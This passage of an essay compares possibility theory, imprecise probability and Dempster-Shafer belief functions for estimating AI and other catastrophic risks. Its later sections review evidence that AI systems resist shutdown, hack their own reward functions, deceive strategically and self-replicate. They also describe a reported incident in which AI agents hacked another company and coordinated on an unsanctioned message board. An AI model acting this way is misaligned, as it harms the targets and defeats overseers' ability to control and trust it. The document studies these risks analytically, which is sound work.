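| Global catastrophe | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.033 |

The regional disaster needs a possibility of 0.3 because of the combined event "some disaster". That event has a probability of 0.3, so its possibility must be at least 0.3, and its possibility equals the larger of the possibilities of the two disasters it combines. Dividing every probability by the largest one, which gives 1, 0.286 and 0.143, would leave "some disaster" with a possibility of 0.286, less than its probability.

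The possibilities 1, 0.3 and 0.1 can't be converted back into a unique set of probabilities, because many sets fit them. Global catastrophe can have a probability of at most 0.1, and the two disasters together can have at most 0.3. The original 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 fit, and so do 0.9, 0.1 and 0, or even 1, 0 and 0. Choosing one set requires an assumption that isn't in the possibilities.

The usual method, called the pignistic rule after the Latin word for a stake in a bet, assumes that ignorance divides equally among outcomes. Suppose the possibilities of no disaster, a regional disaster and a global catastrophe are 1, 0.3 and 0.1. These amount to a weight of 0.7 on "no disaster", 0.2 on "no disaster or a regional one", and 0.1 on "any of the three". The rule splits each weight equally among the outcomes it covers, so global catastrophe gets a third of 0.1. Its figure falls from 10 per cent to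 3.3 per cent without any new evidence. The rule also brings back the problem of how to list the outcomes, since under complete ignorance the probability of each depends on how many are listed.

Dubois and Prade recommend a different conversion for subjective probabilities. A person may offer equal odds on two outcomes because she knows that a coin is fair or because she knows nothing, so her odds don't reveal how much she knows. Dubois and Prade therefore look for the least informed state of knowledge that would lead to the same probabilities under the pignistic rule. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the possibilities are 1, 0.5 and 0.3, and the pignistic rule converts these back to the original probabilities.

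If the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, this method doubles any probability below 50 per cent. It would turn Carlsmith's original 5 per cent for an AI catastrophe into a possibility of 0.1 and a necessity of 0, meaning a probability between 0 and 10 per cent. No formula could have recovered his own range, about 1 to 40 per cent, from the 5 per cent alone. The method is a cautious default for an unexplained number, but asking whoever gave the number for a range is better.

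### Sets of probabilities

Possibility and probability both fit within a broader theory, imprecise probability, which represents a person's state of knowledge as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. An event's lower probability is the lowest value that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and its upper probability is the highest. Dubois and Prade show that necessity (N) and possibility (Π) are the lower and upper probabilities of the set of all probability distributions P that satisfy N ≤ P ≤ Π.

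A person's lower and upper probabilities for an event can be interpreted as betting prices. The lower probability is the most she would pay for a bet that returns £1 if the event occurs, and the upper probability is the least she would accept to sell that bet. De Finetti's credence is the special case in which the two prices are equal. If they are 1p and 10p, she will neither buy nor sell at 5p, which seems reasonable when she has only just heard of the risk, as might be the case with mirror bacteria.

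Experts may also find it easier to agree on an interval than on a single number. Flage, Aven and colleagues, in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, describe a case in which experts agree about the probability of an accident under each set of conditions, but disagree about the conditions. Suppose everyone accepts that 5 million tonnes of soot would bring a 1 per cent chance of global catastrophe and 150 million tonnes a 60 per cent chance. Experts who disagree about the amount of soot could still agree on an interval of 1 to 60 per cent, provided they all thought the true amount lay between 5 and 150 million tonnes. Flage and colleagues warn that such an interval may be very wide, and that agreeing on two limits is sometimes no easier than agreeing on one number.

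Wide intervals are also slow to shrink. If the experts find evidence that is ten times as likely given a coming catastrophe, Bayes' rule changes their interval from 1 to 60 per cent to 9 to 94 per cent. If someone starts with every probability from 0 to 1, such evidence changes each probability in her set, but the set still covers everything from 0 to 1, so the evidence never narrows her range. To avoid this, she has to exclude the most extreme probabilities before she has any evidence, which is the sort of unsupported judgement she was using an interval to avoid.

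### Belief and Plausibility

Possibility theory cannot represent evidence that points in both directions, because either the catastrophe or its absence must have a necessity of zero. The philosopher L. J. Cohen defended a similar rule for courts, arguing that nobody can prove a person partly guilty and partly innocent. But risk assessors often have some evidence on each side.

Dempster-Shafer theory, developed by the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, can combine possibility and probability in one calculus. An assessor distributes a total weight of 1 among statements that the evidence supports, including vague ones such as "either A or not A". Belief in A is the total weight of the statements that imply A. The plausibility of A is the total weight of the statements compatible with A, which equals 1 minus the belief in "not A". When the weighted statements are nested, each implying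 the next, vaguer one, plausibility and belief reduce to possibility and necessity.

Lohn recommends this theory for AI risk and explains it with his example of a die. Three sides are visible, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. Belief in a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. Plausibility is 4/6, because as many as four sides could have one. He writes the evidence as a triplet, [for, against, ignorance], which here is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

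To get a probability from the triplet, Lohn divides the weight for a star by the combined weight for and against it, which gives 1/3. The pignistic rule gives 5/12, because it counts half of the ignorance as weight for a star. Laplace's rule gives each hidden side a 2/5 chance of being a star, so the chance of rolling a star is 11/30. All three answers lie between the Belief and the Plausibility, and we can't tell from the visible sides which is right.

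In another of Lohn's examples, Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80 per cent reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her accusation justifies a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because if she is unreliable, it is not evidence either way. In ordinary probability, the remaining 20 per cent would have to count as the probability that he is innocent, unless the jury had some other estimate of his guilt. The theory works best in cases like this, where people know more about the source of a claim than about the claim itself. That may also be true of some warnings about AI, although nobody has a record of any expert's reliability on human extinction.

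### Combining two experts

Suppose that Miss Scarlett, who is 75 per cent reliable, accuses Professor Plum of the same murder, and that there was only one killer. If the witnesses' reliability were independent, there would be a 60 per cent chance that both were reliable, but they can't both be right. Under Dempster's rule, the jury discards that 60 per cent. This leaves a weight of 0.2 that only Peacock is reliable, 0.15 that only Scarlett is, and 0.05 that neither is. The jury scales these up by dividing each by 0.4, which gives a Belief of 0.5 in Mustard's guilt and 0.375 in Plum's, with 0.125 left for ignorance. Under an alternative, Yager's rule, the jury counts the 60 per cent as ignorance, so its Beliefs stay at 0.2 and 0.15.

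Lohn applies both rules to two imaginary experts who put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 15 and 20 per cent. In his example, an analyst treats the remaining 85 and 80 per cent as evidence against catastrophe, but considers both experts only 30 per cent reliable. She multiplies their figures by 0.3 and assigns the other 0.7 to ignorance. This gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], where the three numbers are the weights for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance. She then multiplies every number in one triplet by every number in the other.

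| | B for: 0.06 | B against: 0.24 | B ignorant: 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A for: 0.045** | 0.0027 (for) | 0.0108 (conflict) | 0.0315 (for) |
| **A against: 0.255** | 0.0153 (conflict) | 0.0612 (against) | 0.1785 (against) |
| **A ignorant: 0.7** | 0.0420 (for) | 0.1680 (against) | 0.4900 (ignorance) |

The weights for catastrophe add up to 0.076, those against to 0.408, and the conflict to 0.026. Yager's rule moves the conflict into ignorance, giving [0.076, 0.408, 0.516]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining weights by 0.974, giving [0.078, 0.419, 0.503]. The results are close because there is little conflict between the experts.

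The combined belief in catastrophe is higher than either expert's, because both rules treat the experts as independent sources whose evidence adds up. If they had read the same articles, Lohn would instead use logarithmic pooling, which gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7] and leaves ignorance unchanged. If ten people read one paper and each reported [0.05, 0.25, 0.7], Dempster's rule would treat their reports as independent and reduce ignorance from 70 per cent to less than 5 per cent. Pooling is therefore usually the safer choice for people who work on AI risk.

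The analyst also had to decide what the experts' 15 and 20 per cent meant, and that decision matters much more than her choice of rule.

| How the analyst reads the rest of each answer | Dempster: Belief, Plausibility | Yager: Belief, Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | 0.32, 1 | 0.32, 1 |
| All evidence against catastrophe | 0.042, 0.042 | 0.03, 0.32 |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | 0.078, 0.58 | 0.076, 0.59 |

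In the second row, Dempster's rule combines estimates of 15 and 20 per cent into one of 4.2 per cent, lower than either. Bayes' rule would give the same result if both experts had started at 50 per cent and then found independent evidence, so Dempster's rule in effect treats both estimates as evidence against catastrophe. If each expert had instead started at 1 per cent and found independent evidence that raised her estimate to 15 or 20 per cent, then by Bayes' rule someone with all of this evidence should reach 81 per cent. An expert's current estimate doesn't show how far, or in which direction, the evidence has moved it, so combining such estimates properly also requires knowing where each expert started.

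This is also why Belief and Plausibility are not always limits on the probability, as Lohn acknowledges. They are safe limits for a single die with hidden sides, but after an analyst has combined conflicting expert judgments, the numbers partly reflect how she handled the conflict.

### Estimates 250 times apart with the same Belief

Lohn uses triplets to reinterpret the 250-fold gap between the worried and sceptical forecasters in the study he cites. He observes that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe. The sceptics might hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. With his formula,

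probability = for ÷ (for + against),

these give 0.1 per cent and 25 per cent. The groups would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe, and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much nobody knows.

Combining possibility and probability in one calculus is attractive, but it depends on a formula that gives strange results when there is little evidence. The table compares this formula with the pignistic rule, which for two outcomes adds half of the weight assigned to ignorance to the weight for catastrophe.

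| Triplet | Lohn's formula | Pignistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] (sceptics) | 0.001 | 0.2505 |
| [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] (concerned) | 0.25 | 0.4995 |
| [0.001, 0, 0.999] | 1 | 0.5005 |
| [0, 0, 1] | undefined | 0.5 |

The last two rows are the most damaging to Lohn's formula. If there is no evidence against a catastrophe, the formula gives it a probability of 1, even if the only evidence for it is a single faint clue about a hazard that nobody has studied. If there is no evidence either way, the formula divides zero by zero.

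Using the formula means assuming that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportions as the available evidence. That is reasonable for a die with half its sides showing, but hard to accept when 99.6 per cent of the evidence is missing. Lohn says in a footnote that, from a Bayesian point of view, ignorance acts as a starting probability of 50 per cent. But combining [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] with that starting probability by Dempster's rule gives almost exactly 50 per cent, not 25.

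The pignistic rule is no better as a guide to extinction, because it gives 50 per cent to any catastrophe about which people know nothing. But it does show how much the result depends on the conversion rule, since Lohn's two triplets differ by a factor of two under this rule instead of 250.

Lohn's observation that the groups could share a Belief still holds under the pignistic rule, though with different triplets. The triplet [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] gives 0.1 per cent, and [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499] gives 25 per cent. But the sceptics now have almost no ignorance, whereas in Lohn's version they were half ignorant. Any two probabilities can share a Belief if it is low enough, so we learn very little about the forecasters from the fact that these two can.

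Lohn claims only that a shared Belief is mathematically possible, and he doubts that the groups had one. The concerned forecasters were impressed by cases in which a more intelligent species had driven a less intelligent one extinct, which suggests that they gave catastrophe a high weight. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow, which suggests that they put a high weight against it. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Lohn reports that nobody has yet explored Belief and Plausibility for AI risk, although the researchers who ran the study now say that alternatives to probability deserve more attention.

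Anyone who asked forecasters for triplets would have to explain what the ignorance figure measures. For the die, it is the share of hidden sides. For AI, Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction of the necessary information they have, but to answer, they would first need to know how much information is necessary. He accepts that Belief and Plausibility are as hard to elicit as probability, and says his main aim is clearer communication. He recommends asking how strong the evidence is on each side, which would help with that aim and doesn't require numerical answers.

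Reporting Plausibility could make communication worse. The concerned group's imaginary triplet has a Plausibility of 0.9985, and Lohn thinks that such "alarmingly large" numbers may motivate more aggressive policy. But a Plausibility close to 1 mainly reflects a lack of evidence against the catastrophe, and the cosmologist's simulation would have an equally high one. A newspaper reader who was told that human extinction was 99.85 per cent plausible would be badly misled.

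### Conflicting experts and Pearl's objections

Lohn admits that the rules for combining evidence can lead to paradoxes, and cites a 1986 article by Zadeh. In Zadeh's best-known example, one doctor is 99 per cent sure that a patient has meningitis and gives 1 per cent to a brain tumour. Another is 99 per cent sure of concussion and also gives 1 per cent to a tumour. Dempster's rule combines these opinions into certainty that the patient has a tumour, because it discards the 99.99 per cent of the weight that falls on conflicting diagnoses and leaves only the tumour.

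The result is too sensitive to small changes in the doctors' opinions. If each doctor moves 0.1 percentage points from her favourite diagnosis to the other doctor's, the Belief in a tumour falls from 100 per cent to about 5 per cent. No rule should be that sensitive to a difference neither doctor would notice. The original result could be defended on the grounds that each doctor had completely ruled out the other's diagnosis, leaving a tumour as the only explanation, and multiplying the probabilities in the ordinary way gives the same answer. Under Yager's rule, the Belief in a tumour in the original example is 0.0001, and nearly everything else is ignorance. This is safer, but it comes close to drawing no conclusion from the doctors' opinions.

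The same thing could happen with experts on extinction. Suppose one expert gives a 99 per cent probability that the cause would be AI, another gives 99 per cent to an engineered pathogen, and each gives the remaining 1 per cent to an asteroid. Dempster's rule would then assign 100 per cent to the asteroid.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl raised objections unrelated to conflict. He argued that Belief measures how likely the evidence is to prove a claim, rather than how likely the claim is to be true. After Peacock's accusation, Mustard's guilt has a Belief of 0.8, but it is more likely than that because he might be guilty even if she is unreliable. Pearl also argued that people who update their Beliefs by the theory's methods can violate basic patterns of good reasoning, and that the results are a poor basis for decisions.

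A simple case illustrates the second problem. Someone writes either "heads" or "tails" on a card, and you have no idea which. She then tosses a fair coin and covers it. In Dempster-Shafer theory, the proposition that the coin matches the card has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1, because it depends on what is on the card and you know nothing about that. If you turn the card over, both numbers become 1/2, whether it reads "heads" or "tails". You know in advance that you will settle on 1/2, so it is hard to see why you shouldn't settle on it now.

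Lohn quotes Pearl's more favourable remark that Belief and Plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". The two views are compatible, because a theory can be good for recording what witnesses said and still be bad for working out what to conclude from it.

### One credence and a report on the evidence

Bayesians reply that no second number is needed. Flage and colleagues discuss the strongest version of this view, that "probability is perfect", which they attribute to Dennis Lindley and Anthony O'Hagan, among others. On this view, people have trouble putting exact numbers on their uncertainty because they measure it poorly, and the remedy is better elicitation.

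Flage and colleagues think this is defensible when the person who estimates the risk also makes the decision, because she knows what her estimate is based on. But a government usually gets its estimates from other people. The researchers point out that every subjective probability is P(A | K), the probability of A given background knowledge K. Two assessors can both say 5 per cent even if one has good models and plenty of data and the other has neither, and an official who sees only the number can't tell which estimate is better supported. Flage and colleagues propose reporting K along with the probability, including how strong the assumptions are and whether experts agree.

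A Bayesian can accept this without giving up probability. She can also report how much new evidence might change her credence. She might say, for example, that her credence in a catastrophe is 5 per cent, and that a year's research has an 80 per cent chance of lowering it to 1.25 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of raising it to 20 per cent. Her current credence must equal the probability-weighted average of the values it may move to, and here 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 20 = 5. This report conveys much of what an ignorance figure is meant to convey, and other people can check it when the research is finished.

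Lohn objects that probability distributions impose a structure that is rarely justified, such as a bell curve, and require the weights of all outcomes to add up to one. But his triplets also impose a structure, since they add up to one and he writes some of them to four decimal places. Flage and colleagues report that many risk analysts object to alternatives to probability because it is unclear what their numbers mean in practice. That objection is fair for Belief and Plausibility in AI catastrophe, but less so for upper and lower probabilities, which people can interpret as betting prices.

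The Bayesian reply is also incomplete. A theorem by the physicist Richard Cox derives the rules of probability from a few assumptions about how degrees of plausibility should behave, but one of these is that a single number represents each degree, so the theorem can't show that one number is enough. When the background knowledge K is nearly empty, reporting it doesn't determine a credence either. Two Bayesians could honestly describe the evidence in the same words and still assign probabilities of 0.1 per cent and 25 per cent. An interval would at least show that the evidence allows both.

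### Joining a probability to a possibility

Possibility and probability do work together in a calculation when some of the steps have a record and others do not. IRIT's *Quantitative possibility theory*, a page by the computer science institute in Toulouse where Dubois and Prade work, describes methods for mixing the two within imprecise probability. Asteroids provide a simple example. If extinction given an impact has a necessity of 0 and a possibility of 1, then

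P(impact) × 0 ≤ P(extinction from an impact) ≤ P(impact) × 1,

so with Ord's figure for impacts the risk is at most 1 in 120,000, and nobody has to guess how likely people are to survive.

The same method does not help when every step towards a hazard is speculative. If we know only that each step towards loss of control over AI is possible, the product of the steps' probabilities can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Narrowing that range requires evidence against at least one step. An analyst who wants a single number has to add an assumption, such as that the alternatives are equally probable, and should state it next to the result, because a different assumption could change the result from 25 to 50 per cent.

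One can also report a credence and the state of the evidence separately. This keeps the most information, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose one hazard has the triplet [0.05, 0.9, 0.05] and another has [0.001, 0.099, 0.9]. Belief is fifty times as high for the first hazard, while Plausibility is nine times as high for the second. Converting each triplet to a single probability doesn't settle the ranking either, because Lohn's formula gives about 5 per cent for the first and 1 per cent for the second, while the pignistic rule gives 7.5 per cent and 45 per cent.

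## Treating plausibility as a matter of degree

Most people who discuss a hazard call it either speculative or real. Several researchers would grade its plausibility instead, but they disagree about what the grades should measure. In *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022) reviewed the definitions that risk analysts use. They found that most definitions treat plausibility as an expression of uncertainty, without making clear how it relates to likelihood or knowledge. In their view, to call a scenario plausible is to judge both how likely it is and how well one's knowledge supports that judgement.

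Some analysts like the word "plausible" because it lets them avoid giving probabilities when they have little to base them on. Glette-Iversen and colleagues instead want an assessor to state the likelihood, as an imprecise probability if necessary, and to grade the strength of her knowledge separately. A speaker in a recording from the University of Stavanger (2025), where the three researchers work, gives an example: the likelihood of an event that kills people is below 1 per cent, and the knowledge behind that figure is strong. If he had only said that such an event was "not very plausible", a listener would have had to guess both the likelihood and the strength of the knowledge.

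The word "real" has a similar problem. Flage, Aven and Glette-Iversen (2024), in *On the use of the term "real risk"*, conclude that a person who calls a risk real is best understood as judging that there is some risk and that relatively strong knowledge supports this judgment. The word does not indicate how large the risk is. An asteroid impact is a real risk in this sense, even at a probability of 1 in 120,000 for the coming century. Glette-Iversen's doctoral thesis, *Contributions to Risk Analysis* (2024), advises against using the term because it is so imprecise.

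### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has tried to keep likelihood and knowledge separate in practice. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), one working group relied mainly on likelihood in the fourth assessment, while another used a mixture of likelihood and confidence. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave all the groups the same rules.

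Under these rules, authors first grade the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They then use both grades to judge their confidence on a five-level scale from very low to very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". Likelihood has its own scale, on which each term stands for a range of probabilities. "Likely" means 66 to 100 per cent, "unlikely" means 0 to 33 per cent, and "exceptionally unlikely" means 0 to 1 per cent.

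Authors may give a likelihood only if their confidence in it is high or very high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only those two grades. An asteroid impact this century would be rated "exceptionally unlikely", but human extinction caused by AI would probably get no likelihood, only "limited evidence, low agreement". Unlike the panel, the Stavanger researchers would ask for a range of probabilities even when knowledge is weak. The panel's rule prevents false precision, but it also withholds numbers for the hazards that policymakers understand least. The guidance partly makes up for this by asking authors to describe unlikely but very harmful outcomes, in words if they can't do so in numbers.

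The middle term on the likelihood scale, "about as likely as not", means a probability of 33 to 66 per cent. Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid authors to use it to express a lack of knowledge. That rules out using the pignistic rule to turn complete ignorance about a catastrophe into a probability of 50 per cent.

The guidance also tells authors to consider grading a cause and its effect separately when a finding depends on both. They may be very unsure whether something will happen but nearly certain what would follow if it did. This is true of physics accidents, and a single grade for "an experiment destroys the Earth" would hide the difference in certainty.

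The scales were designed for climate findings and are too coarse for extinction risks. The sceptical forecasters' 0.12 per cent for an AI catastrophe and a physicist's one in a billion for a collider accident both count as "exceptionally unlikely", though they differ by a factor of more than a million. The scales have had problems with climate findings too. *Confident, likely, or both* reports criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently in the fifth assessment, and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. Having two scales doesn't help much if readers confuse them. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* also cites research in which readers translated the scales' terms into a wide range of numbers.

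### Possibilities that someone has checked

In 2010 the philosopher Gregor Betz proposed grading possibilities by what people have shown about them. The climate scientist Judith Curry describes his scheme in a series of posts on worst-case climate scenarios. A possibility is verified if someone has shown that it is consistent with relevant background knowledge. It is unverified if someone has stated it but nobody has shown it to be either possible or impossible. It is refuted, and no longer considered, if it contradicts that knowledge.

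Distinguishing verified from unverified possibilities usefully refines "we cannot rule it out", which is true of both. A large asteroid impact is a verified possibility, because it has happened. Nobody has verified the cosmologist's scenario, in which someone switches off the simulation we live in, and it is hard to see how anybody could. An unverified possibility is one that nobody has finished checking. It may turn out to be verified or refuted, so calling it unverified doesn't mean it is half possible. A verified possibility can still be unlikely, and Curry thinks that unverified possibilities may be the most informative ones for risk managers.

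Curry turns these ideas into a single scale from 0 to 1. An outcome with strong support from theory and observation gets 1, and one that has happened before under comparable conditions gets at least 0.8. An outcome that depends on a model and on the plausibility of its inputs gets between 0.1 and 0.5. Outcomes whose consistency with background knowledge is in dispute get less than 0.1, a range she calls "borderline impossible". She says these values don't map directly to probabilities.

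The scale doesn't fit the possibility theory she starts from, in which complete ignorance about an event gives it the highest value. On her scale, an event needs strong positive support to get 1, and serious disagreement among experts is enough to put it near the bottom. If half the specialists on a hazard consider it possible and half consider it impossible, that is a reason to be unsure, but the label "borderline impossible" suggests that the second group is right.

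### Uuk and colleagues on loss of control

The most detailed attempt to grade the plausibility of an AI catastrophe is *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026). It examines the scenario in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system, particularly one that seeks power and resists correction. Uuk and colleagues cite Glette-Iversen and colleagues' definition of plausibility but leave likelihood out of their own. They argue that exact probabilities would be hard to justify here, whereas people can judge the quality of scientific evidence. Their grades therefore depend on how good the evidence is and which way it points.

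The researchers took eight properties from published accounts of how people might lose control of AI, and selected 19 studies that tested AI systems for these properties. Some studies tested more than one property, which gave 25 assessments. Three of the researchers scored each assessment on three kinds of validity.

- Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. A system that seems to know it is being tested may only have memorised the test.
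- Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property or only a small part of it.
- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. A single "insufficient" made the assessment "speculative". If no score was "insufficient" and at least two of the three were "reasonable", the assessment was "highly plausible" when the evidence supported the property and "highly implausible" when it went against it. The remaining assessments were "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

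The property then gets a label based on all its assessments. Ignoring speculative assessments, it is "highly plausible" if at least one assessment is highly plausible and none points towards implausibility, and "highly implausible" in the reverse case. It is "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible" if the best evidence is weak and mostly points in that direction. It is "speculative" if all its assessments are speculative, or if good assessments conflict and neither side predominates. The last column of the table below gives the labels that Uuk and colleagues think a stricter and a more lenient rater would have reached.

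| Property of an AI system | Assessments for, against | Label | Strict, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (plans and acts on its own) | 3, 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative, highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copies itself and maintains the copies) | 1, 1 | Speculative | Speculative, weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learns a goal that fits its training but not its later use) | 1, 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative, weakly plausible |
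| Persuasion (changes people's minds) | 2, 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative, weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploits flaws in how its training rewards it) | 2, 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative, weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resists being shut down) | 2, 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative, weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knows and uses facts about itself and its circumstances) | 3, 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible, weakly plausible |
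| Strategic deception (causes false beliefs to get what it is after) | 6, 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible, highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". None of the 19 studies scores "reasonable" for external validity, and many of the experiments are rather artificial. One study of self-preservation put 16 models in a crisis where harmful action was the only way to preserve their goals, so the models may have been solving the problem they were given. In a study of reward hacking, researchers trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models went on to rewrite their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do, and further training didn't eliminate the behaviour. But these models did it less than 1 per cent of the time, and it's unclear whether models would do it without that unusual training.

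The label for situational awareness depends most on one study by Phuong and colleagues, in which models failed tests designed to rule out memorisation. That study is the only one of the 25 assessments to earn a "highly" label. Two of the three raters found its construct validity reasonable, and two of the three found its content validity reasonable. If one rater in either majority had been more cautious, the study would have been labelled "weakly implausible" instead.

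The three raters agreed unanimously on 60 per cent of the 75 scores. A standard measure of agreement, on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, gives 0.24. Uuk and colleagues point out that this measure is harsh when one answer is very common, and 79 per cent of the individual ratings were "proceed with caution". A measure that allows for this gives 0.67. Both figures are informative. The raters agreed that most of the studies were middling, but they agreed much less about which were better or worse than that, and the exceptions do most of the work in the rules. (The raters also saw lists of possible flaws generated by AI models, so their judgements may not have been fully independent.)

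The label "weakly plausible" doesn't mean that loss of control has a low probability, and "weakly implausible" doesn't mean that future systems will lack situational awareness. The models in these studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, more than a year before the assessment came out. The researchers also chose studies partly for their influence, and striking positive results attract more attention than null results. This bias makes it less impressive that the evidence is mostly positive, but it doesn't explain why the evidence is weak.

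It is also unclear how much stronger the evidence could get. Uuk and colleagues suspect that nobody can responsibly run a realistic test of the most dangerous properties, much as nobody can safely release a mirror bacterium to see whether it spreads. But under their rules, a study can be "highly plausible" with only a cautious score for external validity if it measures the right thing and covers it well. Better laboratory tests could therefore still change most of these labels.

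### What the incidents of 2026 would change

Uuk and colleagues stopped looking for studies in August 2025, so their labels do not reflect what happened the following summer, when agents run by the developer OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to form an independent view of the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, they describe an attack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on a shared message board nobody had sanctioned.

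Unlike the experiments, the incident involved a real company, so AI agents have now done such a thing outside a simulation, which shows that they are capable of it. The incident is strong evidence of agency, but less clearly evidence about the other properties. Breaking into another company's systems is autonomous replication only if the agents also copy themselves and keep the copies running. Whether the incident involved strategic deception depends on what the agents were trying to do.

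According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says an investigation of such an incident should establish, among other things, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they took steps to deceive people, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Without those answers, two people can accept every reported fact about the hack and still disagree about whether the agents were pursuing their own goals or doing an assigned task in an unacceptable way.

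Under the rubric, a single model in a single scenario counts as severe sample bias, which makes external validity "insufficient" and the evidence "speculative". A rater who applied the rules literally could therefore call a hack that actually happened speculative evidence of an AI system's ability to hack. The rules were written for experiments, where one case may be a fluke of the design, and incidents need a different standard. An incident can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens, because nobody has counted the times similar agents behaved well.

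One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the hack "a major warning shot". That seems fair for the early steps towards losing control. The case for the later steps, in which a system keeps its power after people try to take it back and then does irreversible harm, rests on much the same arguments as before. How much the hack should change someone's credence in extinction depends on which steps they doubted. A sceptic who already expected AI agents to break into companies but thought people would easily stop them has learned little from the break-in itself, and should look closely at how people stopped it.

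### Whether the labels form one scale

On the five-label scale from "highly implausible" to "highly plausible", the middle label, "speculative", can mean weak or conflicting evidence rather than a medium amount of plausibility. Four of the 25 assessments got this label, and all four found evidence for the property in tests that the raters considered inadequate. Autonomous replication, as a property, got the label because its only two assessments, both reasonably good, disagree. A property that nobody had tested would presumably get it too. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in a footnote, where they tell readers to look at the direction of the evidence even when the label is "speculative".

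Finding a flaw in the evidence can also make a label more definite. One rater thought that both studies of replication had insufficient content validity, but the other two outvoted him. If a second rater had agreed with him about the negative study, that study would have become speculative, leaving the positive one unopposed, and the label for replication would have become "weakly plausible". If the second rater had instead agreed with him about the positive study, the label would have become "weakly implausible". Similarly, the strictest scoring of situational awareness gives the most extreme label in the whole assessment. This makes some sense, because a conflict does disappear if one side's evidence turns out to be worthless, but it means that the labels don't measure how much good evidence there is.

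The ratings don't reflect the number of studies either. Strategic deception and goal misgeneralisation are both rated "weakly plausible", although strategic deception has seven assessments and goal misgeneralisation has one, which may only have recorded random or inconsistent behaviour.

The labels are also hard to combine. Uuk and colleagues decline to calculate a grade for loss of control from the grades for its component properties, because nobody has a validated model of how those properties combine. They are right, because the labels are not probabilities that can be multiplied, and they do not show how much the properties depend on one another.

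This makes their summary of the whole scenario as "weakly plausible" a little puzzling. They describe the properties as necessary for loss of control, and a scenario can't be more probable than any of its necessary parts. If grades worked the same way, the scenario would get the lowest grade among its parts, which is "weakly implausible", the grade for situational awareness. They explain that the summary describes the general state of the evidence and is not a composite grade. That description is fair, since six of the eight properties are "weakly plausible", but a reader who sees the phrase in a headline will take it as a verdict on the scenario.

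Finally, we cannot calculate an expected loss from a grade of plausibility. Suppose that a government can prevent either a disaster that has a 50 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people, or a "weakly plausible" one that would kill 8 billion. The expected loss from the first is 5,000 deaths. The expected loss from the second is greater only if its probability is above 1 in 1.6 million, and a "weakly plausible" disaster could have a probability above or below that.

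### Plausible without evidence

In all these schemes, a scenario becomes plausible as evidence for it accumulates, and perhaps probable once there is enough. Fox (1985) defined the terms differently. He wanted computer programs that could reason about uncertain matters, such as a diagnosis, without needing numbers that nobody had.

On his definitions, a claim is possible if no condition necessary for it is violated, regardless of the evidence for or against it. A claim is plausible if it is possible, there is an argument for it, and no incompatible claim is more plausible. The argument might be an analogy, a general principle that covers the case, or a causal model from which the claim follows. A claim is probable if it is possible, there is at least one piece of evidence for it, and no incompatible claim is more probable. The evidence might be an observation or a sign that usually accompanies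 what is claimed.

Plausible and probable claims both have to be possible, but a claim can be either one without being the other, so plausibility isn't a middle step between possibility and probability. In Fox's example, a physicist might derive the existence of a subatomic particle from certain assumptions, which makes the particle plausible before anyone has observed a trace of it. A claim can also be probable before it is plausible, as when doctors notice that a symptom often accompanies a disease long before anyone can explain the connection.

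A claim can be plausible even when the evidence is against it. Fox imagines a program that recommends surveillance of a country if it is unclear whether someone is about to invade it. There may be much evidence that the neighbours are friendly, but if some country would benefit from invading, it remains unclear whether anyone is about to invade, and the program still recommends surveillance.

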